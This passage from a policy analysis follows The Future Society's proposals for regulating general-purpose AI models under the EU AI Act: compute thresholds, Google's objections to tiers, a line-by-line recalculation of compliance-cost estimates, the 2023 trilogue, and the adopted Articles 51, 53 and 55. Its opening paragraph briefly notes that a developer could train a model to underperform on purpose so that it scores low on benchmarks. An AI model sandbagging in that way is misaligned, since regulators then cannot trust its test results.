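Whether to sort models by compute despite these problems depends on the alternatives. Despite their criticism, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that the law needs clear criteria, because a qualitative test with several parts would leave too much uncertainty. Test scores would be clear, but models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. Bas reports that Moës and Ryan wanted to avoid these problems by using benchmarks that measure how well a model generalises. One was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The idea resembles the generality test Moës proposed in 2022. Bas thought the methods still needed work and advised against adopting them yet, but wanted the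 law to let regulators use them later. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since outlined a method that divides generality into cognitive domains and tests a model in each.

Without such a test, compute is a reasonable first filter, as long as a regulator can also add dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A fixed compute threshold without that power would be much harder to defend after R1.

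### Google's case against tiers

In October 2023 Google set out its objections to tiers in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The paper responded to a plan from Spain, which then held the Council presidency, and doesn't mention the blueprint. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement on the same plan, describes some transparency duties for all foundation models, further duties for "very capable" ones, and a third category for general-purpose AI systems "at scale". The Future Society had published the blueprint a few weeks before Google's paper, but much of the blueprint's design bears on Google's objections.

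Google complained that the categories overlapped. It saw no clear difference between an ordinary foundation model and general-purpose AI, and feared that companies would face two sets of rules for the same technology. The blueprint largely avoids this problem because each general-purpose model is either Type-I or Type-II, and the Type-I duties are a subset of the Type-II duties. A company can still have products in more than one tier, as OpenAI would with GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but its duties for the model and for the chatbot would cover different things.

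Google also found the concepts unclear. It argued that nobody had identified a specific risk from general-purpose AI "at scale", so lawmakers could not write proportionate requirements for it. The Future Society had at least tried to identify such risks with its seven challenges, but its upper tiers mix two concepts. Schwab and colleagues point out that generality describes the range of tasks a model can do, while "frontier" describes how capable it is compared with other models of its time. The Future Society said it distinguished its tiers by generality, yet it called the top one cutting-edge. The summary does not make clear which tier would include a model that can do a very wide range of tasks but is not near the cutting edge at any of them.

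The most detailed objection in Google's paper is that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Google argued that more compute brings more capability only if the model's architecture, training algorithm and dataset stay the same, and that in practice they keep changing. It gave Meta's LLaMA and Mistral 7B as examples of small models that performed surprisingly well.

LLaMA is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which has about thirteen times as many, on most benchmarks. But Meta trained that version on a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, so its training compute was about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's. Compute still ranks the two models wrongly, but by much less than parameter count does. Google's paper treats the two measures as much the same.

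Google also correctly noted that two models trained with equal compute can pose different risks, for example if only one developer checks its data for bias and keeps testing the model for safety. But the blueprint used tiers to decide which developers must do that kind of work, and a developer already doing it would find the requirements easier to meet. Google preferred to judge models by their performance in tests, and compared this to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting how its maker built it. But EU law sorts vehicles by features such as mass and number of seats before crash-testing them, because the category determines which tests apply. Compute would have a similar role in the blueprint.

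In the long term, The Future Society and Google both wanted to sort models by measuring what they can do. Google conceded that the necessary benchmarks were "not commonly established or defined", and that even good ones would measure capability and not risk. The Future Society proposed using compute in the meantime. Google wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, and wanted the Commission to work with industry and other experts to draw up a code of practice for the most advanced models. If lawmakers insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted them to define it by performance and leave the details to voluntary codes. In the hiring example, Google's main proposal would again attach the duties to the use of the model, although only the model's developer can retrain it.

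Google's position on outside testers makes it hard to sort models into tiers by performance. Google opposed a general requirement for external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It argued that there were no settled standards, that too few people were qualified, and that testers might see the secrets of several competing companies. It wanted providers to assess themselves, with regulators able to check their work and outside access to a company's systems only as a last resort. These are fair concerns about testing every model. But if scores decide which companies have the strictest duties, a provider that runs its own tests has a reason to want a low score. To know whether the provider had tested honestly, a regulator would need the access that Google wanted to limit.

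## Estimating what compliance would cost

The Future Society's December 2023 memo, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, mainly estimated what Article 28b would cost the developer of a large model. The estimates ranged from 0.07% of the investment in the model, for one trained with 10^26 FLOP, to 1.34%, for one trained with 10^24 FLOP. The Future Society called this cost negligible.

The memo describes its calculations as "back-of-the-envelope", but it gives enough detail for anyone to repeat them. The estimated cost of compliance is roughly a million euros for developers of every size, so its percentage of investment depends mostly on what counts as investment. For a company like OpenAI, the share stays near 1% or below on most definitions, while for a small developer it could be several per cent, perhaps as much as ten.

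### What Article 28b required

The memo reproduces Article 28b, whose core duties were the same for every foundation model, and puts a price on some of those duties.

| Duty | In the cost estimate? |
|---|---|
| Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks, with the help of independent experts | Yes, as internal and external evaluation |
| Train only on datasets whose sources and possible biases the developer has examined | No |
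| Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity | Only the testing |
| Reduce energy use and make consumption measurable | No |
| Write technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model | Yes |
| Set up a quality management system | Yes |
| Register the model in an EU database and keep the documentation for ten years | No |
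| For generative AI: tell users that they are dealing with AI, guard against illegal content and summarise the copyrighted training data | No |

Interpretability is how well people can explain a model's output from what happens inside it, and corrigibility is how easily they can correct its behaviour. A quality management system is a company's set of written procedures for designing, testing and documenting its products.

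The Future Society chose this text because it was the most "heavy-handed" version still under negotiation. Any compromise would probably be cheaper, so the cost of Article 28b would be an "upper bound" on the cost of the final rules. The choice is sensible, but the estimate is not necessarily an upper bound, because it could understate the cost of Article 28b itself. The memo counts only what it considers new expenses. It argues, for example, that developers already train their models to filter harmful speech and that energy-efficient hardware saves them money.

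### Rebuilding the figures

The Future Society estimates that the internal evaluation of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take five people three months. Three would be operations and legal staff, each earning €200,000 a year. The other two would be researchers who try to make the model misbehave, each earning €424,906 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found for such work, in an Anthropic job advertisement. Three months' pay for all five comes to about €362,500. They would be in addition to the testers these companies already employ. According to the memo, salaries in San Francisco are usually two to three times those in Europe.

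The external evaluation lasts a month. Outside experts work ten days at $3,000 a day, about €28,000 in total. The developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half employees to help them, which costs about €34,000, and pays the evaluator a flat €30,000 for support costs. The Future Society based the flat fee on safety assessments in other industries, which cost from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. The three items total about €92,000. The Future Society assumed that one model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation, so it multiplied the total by 1.1 and got €101,162.

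The Future Society put the cost of documentation and quality management at €360,000. It took the figures from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which had estimated €20,000 to €30,000 for documenting a high-risk AI system and about €330,000 for a quality management system.

The total is €823,662, against an investment of €60,683,754. But dividing one by the other does not quite give the published percentage:

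823,662 ÷ 60,683,754 = 1.36%

823,662 ÷ (60,683,754 + 823,662) = 1.34%

The Future Society evidently added the cost of compliance to the investment before dividing, although its table of investments leaves that cost out. This changes the result very little, but readers need the step to reproduce the headline figure.

| | 10^24 FLOP | GPT-4 (2.15 × 10^25 FLOP) | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €507,500 | €644,042 |
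| External evaluation | €101,162 | €160,939 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance | €823,662 | €1,028,439 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €456.5 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance share | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

In the memo, larger models need only a little more testing. Internal evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. The chance of failing the external evaluation rises to 75% for GPT-4 and 90% at 10^26 FLOP, where each evaluation also lasts three months. Even so, compliance at 10^26 FLOP costs only 1.7 times as much as at 10^24, while the investment is 33 times as large. The 0.07% figure is for a hypothetical model, since no company had yet trained one of that size.

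### Chips and salaries

The Future Society started from GPT-4 and scaled the hardware up or down in proportion to training compute. It assumed that OpenAI needed 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at $12,500 each, about €289 million. Other hardware, mostly for networking, came to €124 million, energy to €2 million and a year's staff to €41 million. (A footnote gives €111 million for the other hardware, apparently because it mixes in a second, lower estimate of the chip bill. The correction would move GPT-4's share from 0.22% to 0.23%.)

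So the investment includes the full purchase price of the chips. The Future Society defended this by arguing that capital is the bottleneck, that cloud companies often could not supply enough chips at once, and that leading developers were buying their own. But a developer keeps the chips after training and can use them for its next model. The memo's answer is that it also leaves out the lasting value of compliance. A quality management system does have lasting value, but an evaluation of GPT-4 is of little use for its successor.

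The choice makes a large difference. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Counting only the share of the hardware's value that OpenAI used up in the final training run, plus electricity, it arrived at $40 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* puts the computing for GPT-4 at $78 million, an estimate based on cloud rental prices. The calculations below convert each figure at the memo's exchange rate, about €0.93 to the dollar, and add the memo's €41.4 million for staff.

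| What counts as the cost of computing for GPT-4 | Total with staff | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware at purchase price, Cottier and colleagues | €782 million | 0.13% |
| Hardware at purchase price plus energy, The Future Society | €457 million | 0.22% |
| Rental price, Stanford HAI | €114 million | 0.9% |
| Hardware value used up plus energy, Cottier and colleagues | €78 million | 1.3% |

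Cottier and colleagues consider the hardware's purchase price more relevant to who can afford to enter the market, and the value used up more relevant to the economics of training and running models over time. A duty that returns with every new model should be compared with the value used up, so the memo's 0.22% is probably too low by a factor of four to six. But an added cost of 1.3% would hardly have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost at $90 million when they include experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run, which would bring the share back below 1%.

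The 10^26 case is even more sensitive to this choice. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts training at that level at around $100 million, about a twentieth of the memo's €1.99 billion. Compliance would cost about 1.5% of that figure, 20 times the memo's 0.07% but still small.

The assumption about salaries matters more for small developers. The Future Society took OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022, $89 million, and attributed half (€41.4 million) to GPT-4. It then used that figure for every size of model. As a result, staff costs make up 9% of the investment in GPT-4 but 68% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is one-twentieth the size of GPT-4.

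Suppose instead that a smaller company trains a 10^24 FLOP model with €5 million in labour costs. Hardware and energy stay at €19.3 million, so the total investment falls to €24.3 million and compliance costs rise to 3.4% of it. A company of that size might also rent its chips. The memo's figures imply that it would need about 1,160, which a cloud company could supply far more easily than 25,000. Scaling Stanford HAI's estimate down to 10^24 FLOP gives a rental bill of about €3.4 million and a total investment of €8.4 million. Compliance would then cost almost 10% of the total, or about 7.5% if the company paid its compliance staff half of what San Francisco employers do. An expense of that size could delay a hire or a product.

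The memo assumed that the law would have tiers and left out models below 10^24 FLOP. But Article 28b had no tiers, so it would also have applied to BLOOM, the open-source model mentioned earlier. Cottier and colleagues cite a grant description that puts the whole BLOOM project at €3 million, including preliminary experiments. The memo's estimated compliance cost for a 10^24 FLOP model is about a quarter of that. Counting salaries outside the grant would reduce that share, and a smaller model might need less testing, but the cost would still not be "negligible". This is a good argument for tiers, which The Future Society already wanted, but it weakens the case for calling Article 28b cheap without mentioning the size of the model.

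The gap between large and small developers has probably widened since. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for training 2026's leading models, so a million euros is a smaller share for their developers than it was for OpenAI in 2023. Meanwhile, computing has become cheaper, with chips delivering about 38% more performance per dollar each year, according to Cottier and colleagues. After three years, the hardware for a 10^24 model would cost about two-fifths as much. If testing and paperwork cost the same, the share taken by compliance would rise from 3.4% to 6.7% for the company with the €5 million payroll.

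### Costs the memo leaves out

Data governance is the largest duty without a cost estimate. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, and examining the sources and biases of that much text could take a team much longer than three months. A developer that already filters its data would have done some of this work.

The memo also estimates the cost of testing a model but not of the work needed to make it pass. For instance, Article 28b required appropriate levels of interpretability, and researchers still understand little of what happens inside large models. If a model fails its external evaluation, the memo adds the cost of a second one, which it assumes the model will pass. It leaves out the cost of retraining the model in between and any income the developer loses during the delay. For GPT-4, which the memo gives a 75% chance of failing, these omitted costs could easily exceed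 the cost of the evaluation.

The memo's per-model estimate leaves out yearly costs, although Article 28b applied throughout a model's life. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the yearly upkeep of a quality management system at €71,400. It was published by CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose researchers had worked on the study behind the Commission's cost figures. Five years of upkeep would add €357,000, more than the system cost to set up. But a company needs only one such system, and the memo includes its full cost in the estimate for every model, so a developer that releases several models a year would pay less per model than the memo estimates.

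The price of external evaluation may be the least certain figure. In 2023 academics and non-profits did most of this work, so there was no market price, and The Future Society assumed that evaluations would resemble routine product inspections once the market matured. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for more demanding audits, in which outsiders use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to check a developer's safety and security claims. Ten days of expert time would cover little of such an audit. If the audit cost €1 million, compliance costs would rise to 2.8% of the memo's investment figure for a 10^24 FLOP model and 0.4% for GPT-4.

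The omitted items would change the result for the largest companies only if they were very expensive. They would have to add €3.5 million to bring GPT-4's compliance cost up to 1% of the memo's investment figure. For the smaller company that rents its chips, an extra €820,000 or so would double the cost's share of investment, which is already close to 10%.

### Industry's €300,000

Industry groups gave a much more alarming estimate. *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*, a joint statement by the European technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE and national associations, appeared on 23 November 2023, in time for the final negotiations. It warned that a firm with 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" for putting a single AI-enabled product on the market, and attributed this figure to the Commission's data.

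In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the Act would cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, and the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS objected that the think tank had misused its research. The €400,000 figure was probably the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, plus a year's upkeep. Only providers of high-risk systems needed such a system, and many already had one. The €30 billion figure apparently came from applying a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. CEPS had assumed that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, and had meant the 17% to apply only to companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements.

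Commission staff went further and left quality management out of their own cost estimate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they thought including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems had such procedures. The Future Society cautiously included it at the full €330,000. DIGITALEUROPE's figure most likely comes from the same estimate. If so, The Future Society used the number to argue that the rules were cheap within weeks of DIGITALEUROPE using it to argue that they were expensive.

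They could do so because they were describing different companies. The Future Society compared the expense with the tens or hundreds of millions that a developer invests in a model. A firm with 50 employees might have a turnover of €5 million, and €330,000 is 6.6% of that. The duties also differ. In the hiring example, the software firm needs a quality management system because recruitment is a high-risk use, and it would need one even if negotiators deleted Article 28b. Deleting the article might raise the firm's costs, because it required model developers to supply documentation that helps such firms comply. The industry figure reasonably supports helping small makers of high-risk products, but DIGITALEUROPE used it to argue for limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency.

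The memo is of little use to a small company that trains its own model. The recalculation above uses a payroll of €5 million a year, or fifty employees at €100,000 each. Such a company could reasonably worry about Article 28b, and neither side's headline number describes its situation.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No general-purpose AI provider appears to have published what it spends on complying with the Act. The best available evidence is qualitative. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations, including firms that develop or work with general-purpose AI. Participants complained of high compliance costs, redundant documentation and a disproportionate burden on small firms. Some also saw compliance as a competitive advantage, as The Future Society had suggested in its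 memo. The German AI Association supported the research. Most of the complaints concern the Act as a whole, so they provide little evidence about the cost for model developers in particular.

Official figures are no more specific. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates administrative savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of changes to digital law. Researchers still go back to the 2021 dispute for numbers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), for example, lists CEPS's article among its references.

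The memo's total also doesn't apply directly to the adopted Act, which requires evaluations only for models with systemic risk. A 10^24 FLOP model would normally be exempt from evaluations, leaving perhaps €30,000 of the memo's €823,662, for documentation. According to Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, most open-source developers wouldn't have to pay even that. But every developer would also have to write a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and the memo doesn't estimate the cost of either.

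Not every developer was already producing the training summary. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That day it also sent requests to developers of some of the most advanced models about security and independent external evaluations. The replies may show the regulator for the first time how much outside testing these companies commission.

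## Defending the rules in the final negotiations

On 24 October 2023 the trilogue negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules for foundation models. Two weeks later France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves, and the dispute lasted until the final session in December. In those weeks The Future Society asked for stricter rules than those being negotiated. In January it urged lawmakers to pass a text weaker than the one it had wanted.

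### How the near-agreement fell apart

Spain's plan for the October meeting had three tiers. As the European AI Forum described it, developers of all foundation models would have had to document their models, their training and the results of their own red-teaming. "Very capable" models, which Spain wanted to identify by compute, would also have had to undergo red-teaming by vetted outsiders. The third tier covered general-purpose AI systems with more than a set number of registered business or retail users.

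According to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023), the Parliament's negotiators were willing to give up Article 28b's uniform duties in exchange for tiered ones. Spain followed up in early November with draft wording that would have required providers of the most powerful models to register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. Spain also wanted to give the Commission alone the power to enforce some of these duties, including the right to demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

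The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament wanted them in the Act itself, so that elected members would decide.

At a technical meeting in the Council on 9 November, several governments objected to any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

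France, Germany and Italy then set out their alternative in a joint paper, which reached the press around 19 November. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report published by Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). According to Agence Europe's summary, the code would have developers publish technical sheets with information on their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. A European body would write guidelines, and the Act's binding rules would focus on AI systems and their uses. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first, so a developer would presumably have had to adopt a code but would initially have faced no penalty for breaking it.

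Kohn and van Neerven call this a U-turn, which describes the negotiations fairly but the Council's longer record less well. The Council's December 2022 position placed duties on general-purpose AI only where it might serve a high-risk use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal, points out that providers could have escaped even those duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. The Parliament came up with the idea of duties on the model whatever its use, and the three governments were refusing a concession that the Council had not yet formally made.

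The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and asked all providers for "model cards", short standard descriptions of how a model works. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Commission would at first identify by compute, would have further duties. The Commission also proposed non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions. The compromise became the basis for the remaining talks, but on 27 November the negotiators parted without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The member states' ambassadors planned another attempt for 1 December, five days before the final trilogue was due to begin.

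### Regulating the model or its use

Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, made the best-known argument against model rules. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared language models to the programming language C. People write malware in C, but governments ban malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate the language.

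The comparison with C works for harms that depend on one company's decision. If a bank uses a model to turn down loans unfairly, a regulator can act against the bank. But C doesn't explain to a beginner how to write malware, and a language model might. C also has nothing like the bias in the hiring tool's model. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that application developers can reduce such errors, but that the model's data and design affect everything built on it. It also pointed out that OpenAI charges for access to its models, which makes them products in the ordinary sense.

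The governments had a more practical worry about competition. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, feared that strict rules would put them further behind American and Chinese companies. Both had influential supporters. Fortune (2023) reported that SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and that Mistral's lobbying was led by Cédric O, a co-founder who had been France's digital minister until the previous year.

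Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha would have been in a strict tier at first, even under a fairly low threshold. In December 2023, The Future Society counted six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stricter duties starting at that threshold would have applied to these competitors first, and to the two European companies only once they trained much larger models, as their governments hoped they would.

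Aleph Alpha, one of the companies on whose behalf Germany opposed binding rules, had also been less hostile to them only weeks earlier. In October it joined the European AI Forum's statement on the Spanish plan, which accepted compulsory red-teaming by outsiders for "closed" models before release and independent audits afterwards. Developers that published their models with documentation on risks would have had no further duties. The signatories objected mainly to FLOP thresholds. They reasonably predicted that any number would need constant updating, but their claim that compute had no correlation with capability was much too strong.

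Smaller firms had an interest in rules for the models they bought. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* asked the negotiators to take full account of small businesses and supported tiered regulation. Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker made an economic case for rules on models. His *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) called the developer the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Correcting an error once in the model costs less than correcting it in a thousand products.

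That argument supports duties on developers but doesn't settle whether a code of conduct could impose them. The Future of Life Institute thought it could not, because a company can leave a voluntary code. X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation, and the Commission could not prevent it. The institute was also unimpressed by model cards, which Google researchers had introduced in 2019 and many developers already published. Developers write their own cards, so a card that omits a dangerous ability looks much like the card for a model that lacks that ability.

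The industry group DigitalEurope (2023) raised a better objection to the tiers, arguing that nobody could measure which models were "very capable" or "high-impact". The Future Society answered that compute could be the measure. In a proposal of 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023) suggested measuring a model's impact on society instead, for example by counting its paying customers, the products built on it, the users of those products or its queries. It wanted the AI Office to choose the measure and set the threshold.

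Rules based on impact would cover a small model that half of Europe's employers used to rank applicants, which a compute threshold would miss. But a regulator can count users only after release, when any harm may already have begun. Users of open models are even harder to count, since the developers often don't know who runs them. Stanford CRFM suggested that companies declare which models their products depend on. The Future Society's measure is more useful for dangers such as help with a cyberattack, because a regulator can apply it before release.

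### The request for 10^24

The Future Society's main public contribution to the dispute was its December memo on compliance costs, which recommended binding rules for models trained with 10^24 FLOP, stricter than those then under negotiation. The organisation was confident that these rules would not hinder innovation or the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of foreign companies to follow EU rules worldwide because making separate products for Europe is too much trouble.

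The organisation counted ten models from private companies above 10^24 FLOP. Only two were above 10^25, one from OpenAI and one from Inflection, though it had not confirmed the Inflection model. Raising the threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 would therefore exclude eight of the ten.

The memo's cost estimates suggest that the six companies could afford stricter duties, but they don't show that those duties were necessary. To justify its request for 10^24, The Future Society also needed evidence that models of that size posed risks that documentation alone would not address. It offered little evidence beyond the general point that more capable models are harder to predict.

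Hacker agreed with the request and cited the memo three times in his statement. He wrote that models at 10^24 FLOP already posed safety and cybersecurity risks, and named GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard as models the lower threshold would cover. He did not give detailed evidence either. He also wrote that compliance would cost about 1% of "total development costs" and that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford it. But the memo's figure was a share of investment, including chips, and could be several times higher for a small developer.

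Hacker went further than The Future Society on other points, wanting red-teaming for every foundation model and a ban on releasing models of around 10^23 FLOP as open source. The thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, so The Future Society's 10^24 was near the middle, slightly closer to the lenient end.

It is unclear exactly which duties the organisation wanted at 10^24. It used Article 28b to set an upper limit on costs, but did not ask the negotiators to adopt that article as it stood.

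Other groups campaigned through open letters. On 26 November, Atomium-EISMD, a science and democracy organisation in Brussels, sent *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. Euronews (2023) reported that in the letter Atomium blamed the three governments' resistance for delaying the Act. Researchers, think tanks and campaigners also signed a letter supporting the Spanish plan, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023). The Future Society linked to the Atomium letter in its memo, but no evidence has been found so far that it signed or organised either letter. It also linked to tieredapproach.eu, a site whose operator remains unknown. No press quotations from its staff during the trilogue have been found.

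### What the negotiators agreed

The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI early in the final session. By 7 December the press had a compromise text that kept the tiers and set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The rules are mainly in Articles 51, 53 and 55 of the adopted Act.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission explains that the first two duties do not apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information. The copyright policy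 and the summary are still compulsory.

Article 51 creates the class of models with systemic risk, and a model can enter it in two ways:

1. **By compute.** The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model does not in fact pose systemic risks.
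2. **By designation.** The Commission can add a model with an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel of independent experts. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

The second route keeps a small part of Spain's third tier. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can presume that it has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This also partly addresses Stanford CRFM's concern about small models with many users.

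The dispute over who should set the criteria also ended in a compromise. The Act sets a numerical threshold, as the Parliament wanted, but the Commission can raise it, lower it or add new thresholds through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

Article 55 lists the additional duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties also apply to open-source models, whose developers may have to do much of this work before release.

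*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that the definition of systemic risk could cause problems. A systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, but less capable models can also cause widespread harm through disinformation or biased output. On a strict reading, a risk that less capable models share would not count as systemic even if it affected millions of people. A broader reading would include such risks where greater capability makes them worse, which seems closer to the purpose of the article.

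### The request and the result

| Issue | The Future Society, September to December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tiers | Three: generative AI systems, Type-I models and Type-II models | Two for models; AI systems have separate rules |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10^24 FLOP | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, plus designation by the Commission |
| Independent testing | No itemised request found; the cost estimate assumes outside evaluation | Evaluation and adversarial testing for systemic-risk models, with no express duty to use outsiders |
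| Quality management | No itemised request found; the cost estimate includes a full system | No such duty for model providers |
| Open source | Special measures proposed, details unknown | Exemption from documentation duties, except for systemic-risk models |
| Enforcement body | Enforcement measures proposed, details unknown | The AI Office, within the Commission |

The Act's structure is close to what The Future Society wanted, because it separates models from systems and uses compute to identify the models subject to the strictest duties. The compute threshold is ten times higher than the one The Future Society requested. The surviving documents are not enough for a firm comparison on outside testing, quality management and open source.

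A single model illustrates the difference in threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is more than six times The Future Society's threshold and a little under two-thirds of the Act's. The organisation's request would have placed stricter binding duties on the company than on ordinary providers. Under the Act, the company must write the documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. If it chooses an open-source licence, it needs only the policy and the summary. Unless the Commission designates the model, Article 55 does not require the company to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack or to report a serious incident.

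Once a model passes 10^24 FLOP, the company can also train it on up to about ten times as much text before the compute presumption adds any duties. A model with 70 billion parameters passes 10^24 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens, but reaches 10^25 only after about 24 trillion.

Hacker considered the lower tier "toothless" for this reason. He wanted all providers to have at least some duties on cybersecurity, illegal content and safety testing, and outsiders to take part in red-teaming for the top tier. Stanford CRFM had also proposed giving approved independent auditors access to high-impact models. The Act did not specify who should do the testing, so supporters of external evaluation would have to raise the issue again in the code of practice.

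### Backing the weaker text

On 30 January 2024, when lawmakers could only accept or reject the agreed text, The Future Society called it "a difficult but successful compromise". It praised the lighter duties for all models and the testing and cybersecurity duties for those with systemic risk. It did not repeat its request for a lower threshold of 10^24. It presented the narrow reach of the strictest rules as a benefit, saying they applied to "a handful of companies" and gave small firms legal clarity. The lower threshold would have kept most of that benefit, because by the organisation's count it would have covered only six companies.

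There were good reasons to support the text anyway. Rejecting it would have reopened the whole law, and France, Germany and Italy, which had stated their preference for self-regulation, would still have been in the Council. Kohn and van Neerven had estimated that the negotiators needed an agreement by about February to finish before the European elections in June. After that, a new Parliament might not have defended model rules as firmly as the old one. The Future Society warned that a replacement would take at least two years. That was, if anything, optimistic, since this law had taken almost three years to reach that point. In the meantime, Europe would have had no AI Act duties for models of any size.

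Accepting the 10^25 threshold also left room to change it later. Hacker urged the Commission to lower it to 10^24 by delegated act, which would need no new law but would be possible only if the Act passed. A delegated act could change the threshold but not the short list of duties in Article 53, and the Commission could also use one to raise the threshold.

The statement's tone is harder to defend. The Future Society wrote that industry groups, small businesses, civil society and academics "overwhelmingly" favoured the Act, although DigitalEurope had rejected a high-impact tier two months earlier. The Future Society may have worried that opponents would use a supporter's criticism to argue for a no vote. But Hacker had welcomed the deal and listed its faults in the same document. The Future Society could have urged governments to vote yes and asked the Commission to lower the threshold afterwards,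 with little risk to the vote.

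## Turning the law into a code of practice

The adopted Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly or who should do the testing. The code of practice was meant to settle such questions, so it gave The Future Society another chance to argue for what the Act had left out. Nicolas Moës made the case for an ambitious code in November 2024, and the organisation published five recommendations on the third draft after it appeared in March 2025. Only the title and a two-sentence summary of the recommendations have been found, so it is unclear what they were or whether the final code includes them.

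### What signing the code does

EU product laws usually set general requirements and leave the technical details to European standards bodies, which write "harmonised standards". The AI Act relies on them too, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its product meets the law unless they have evidence that it doesn't. But no such standards existed for general-purpose AI models when the Act's duties for them began to apply in August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts their adoption in August 2027 or later, and the code is meant to cover the period until then.

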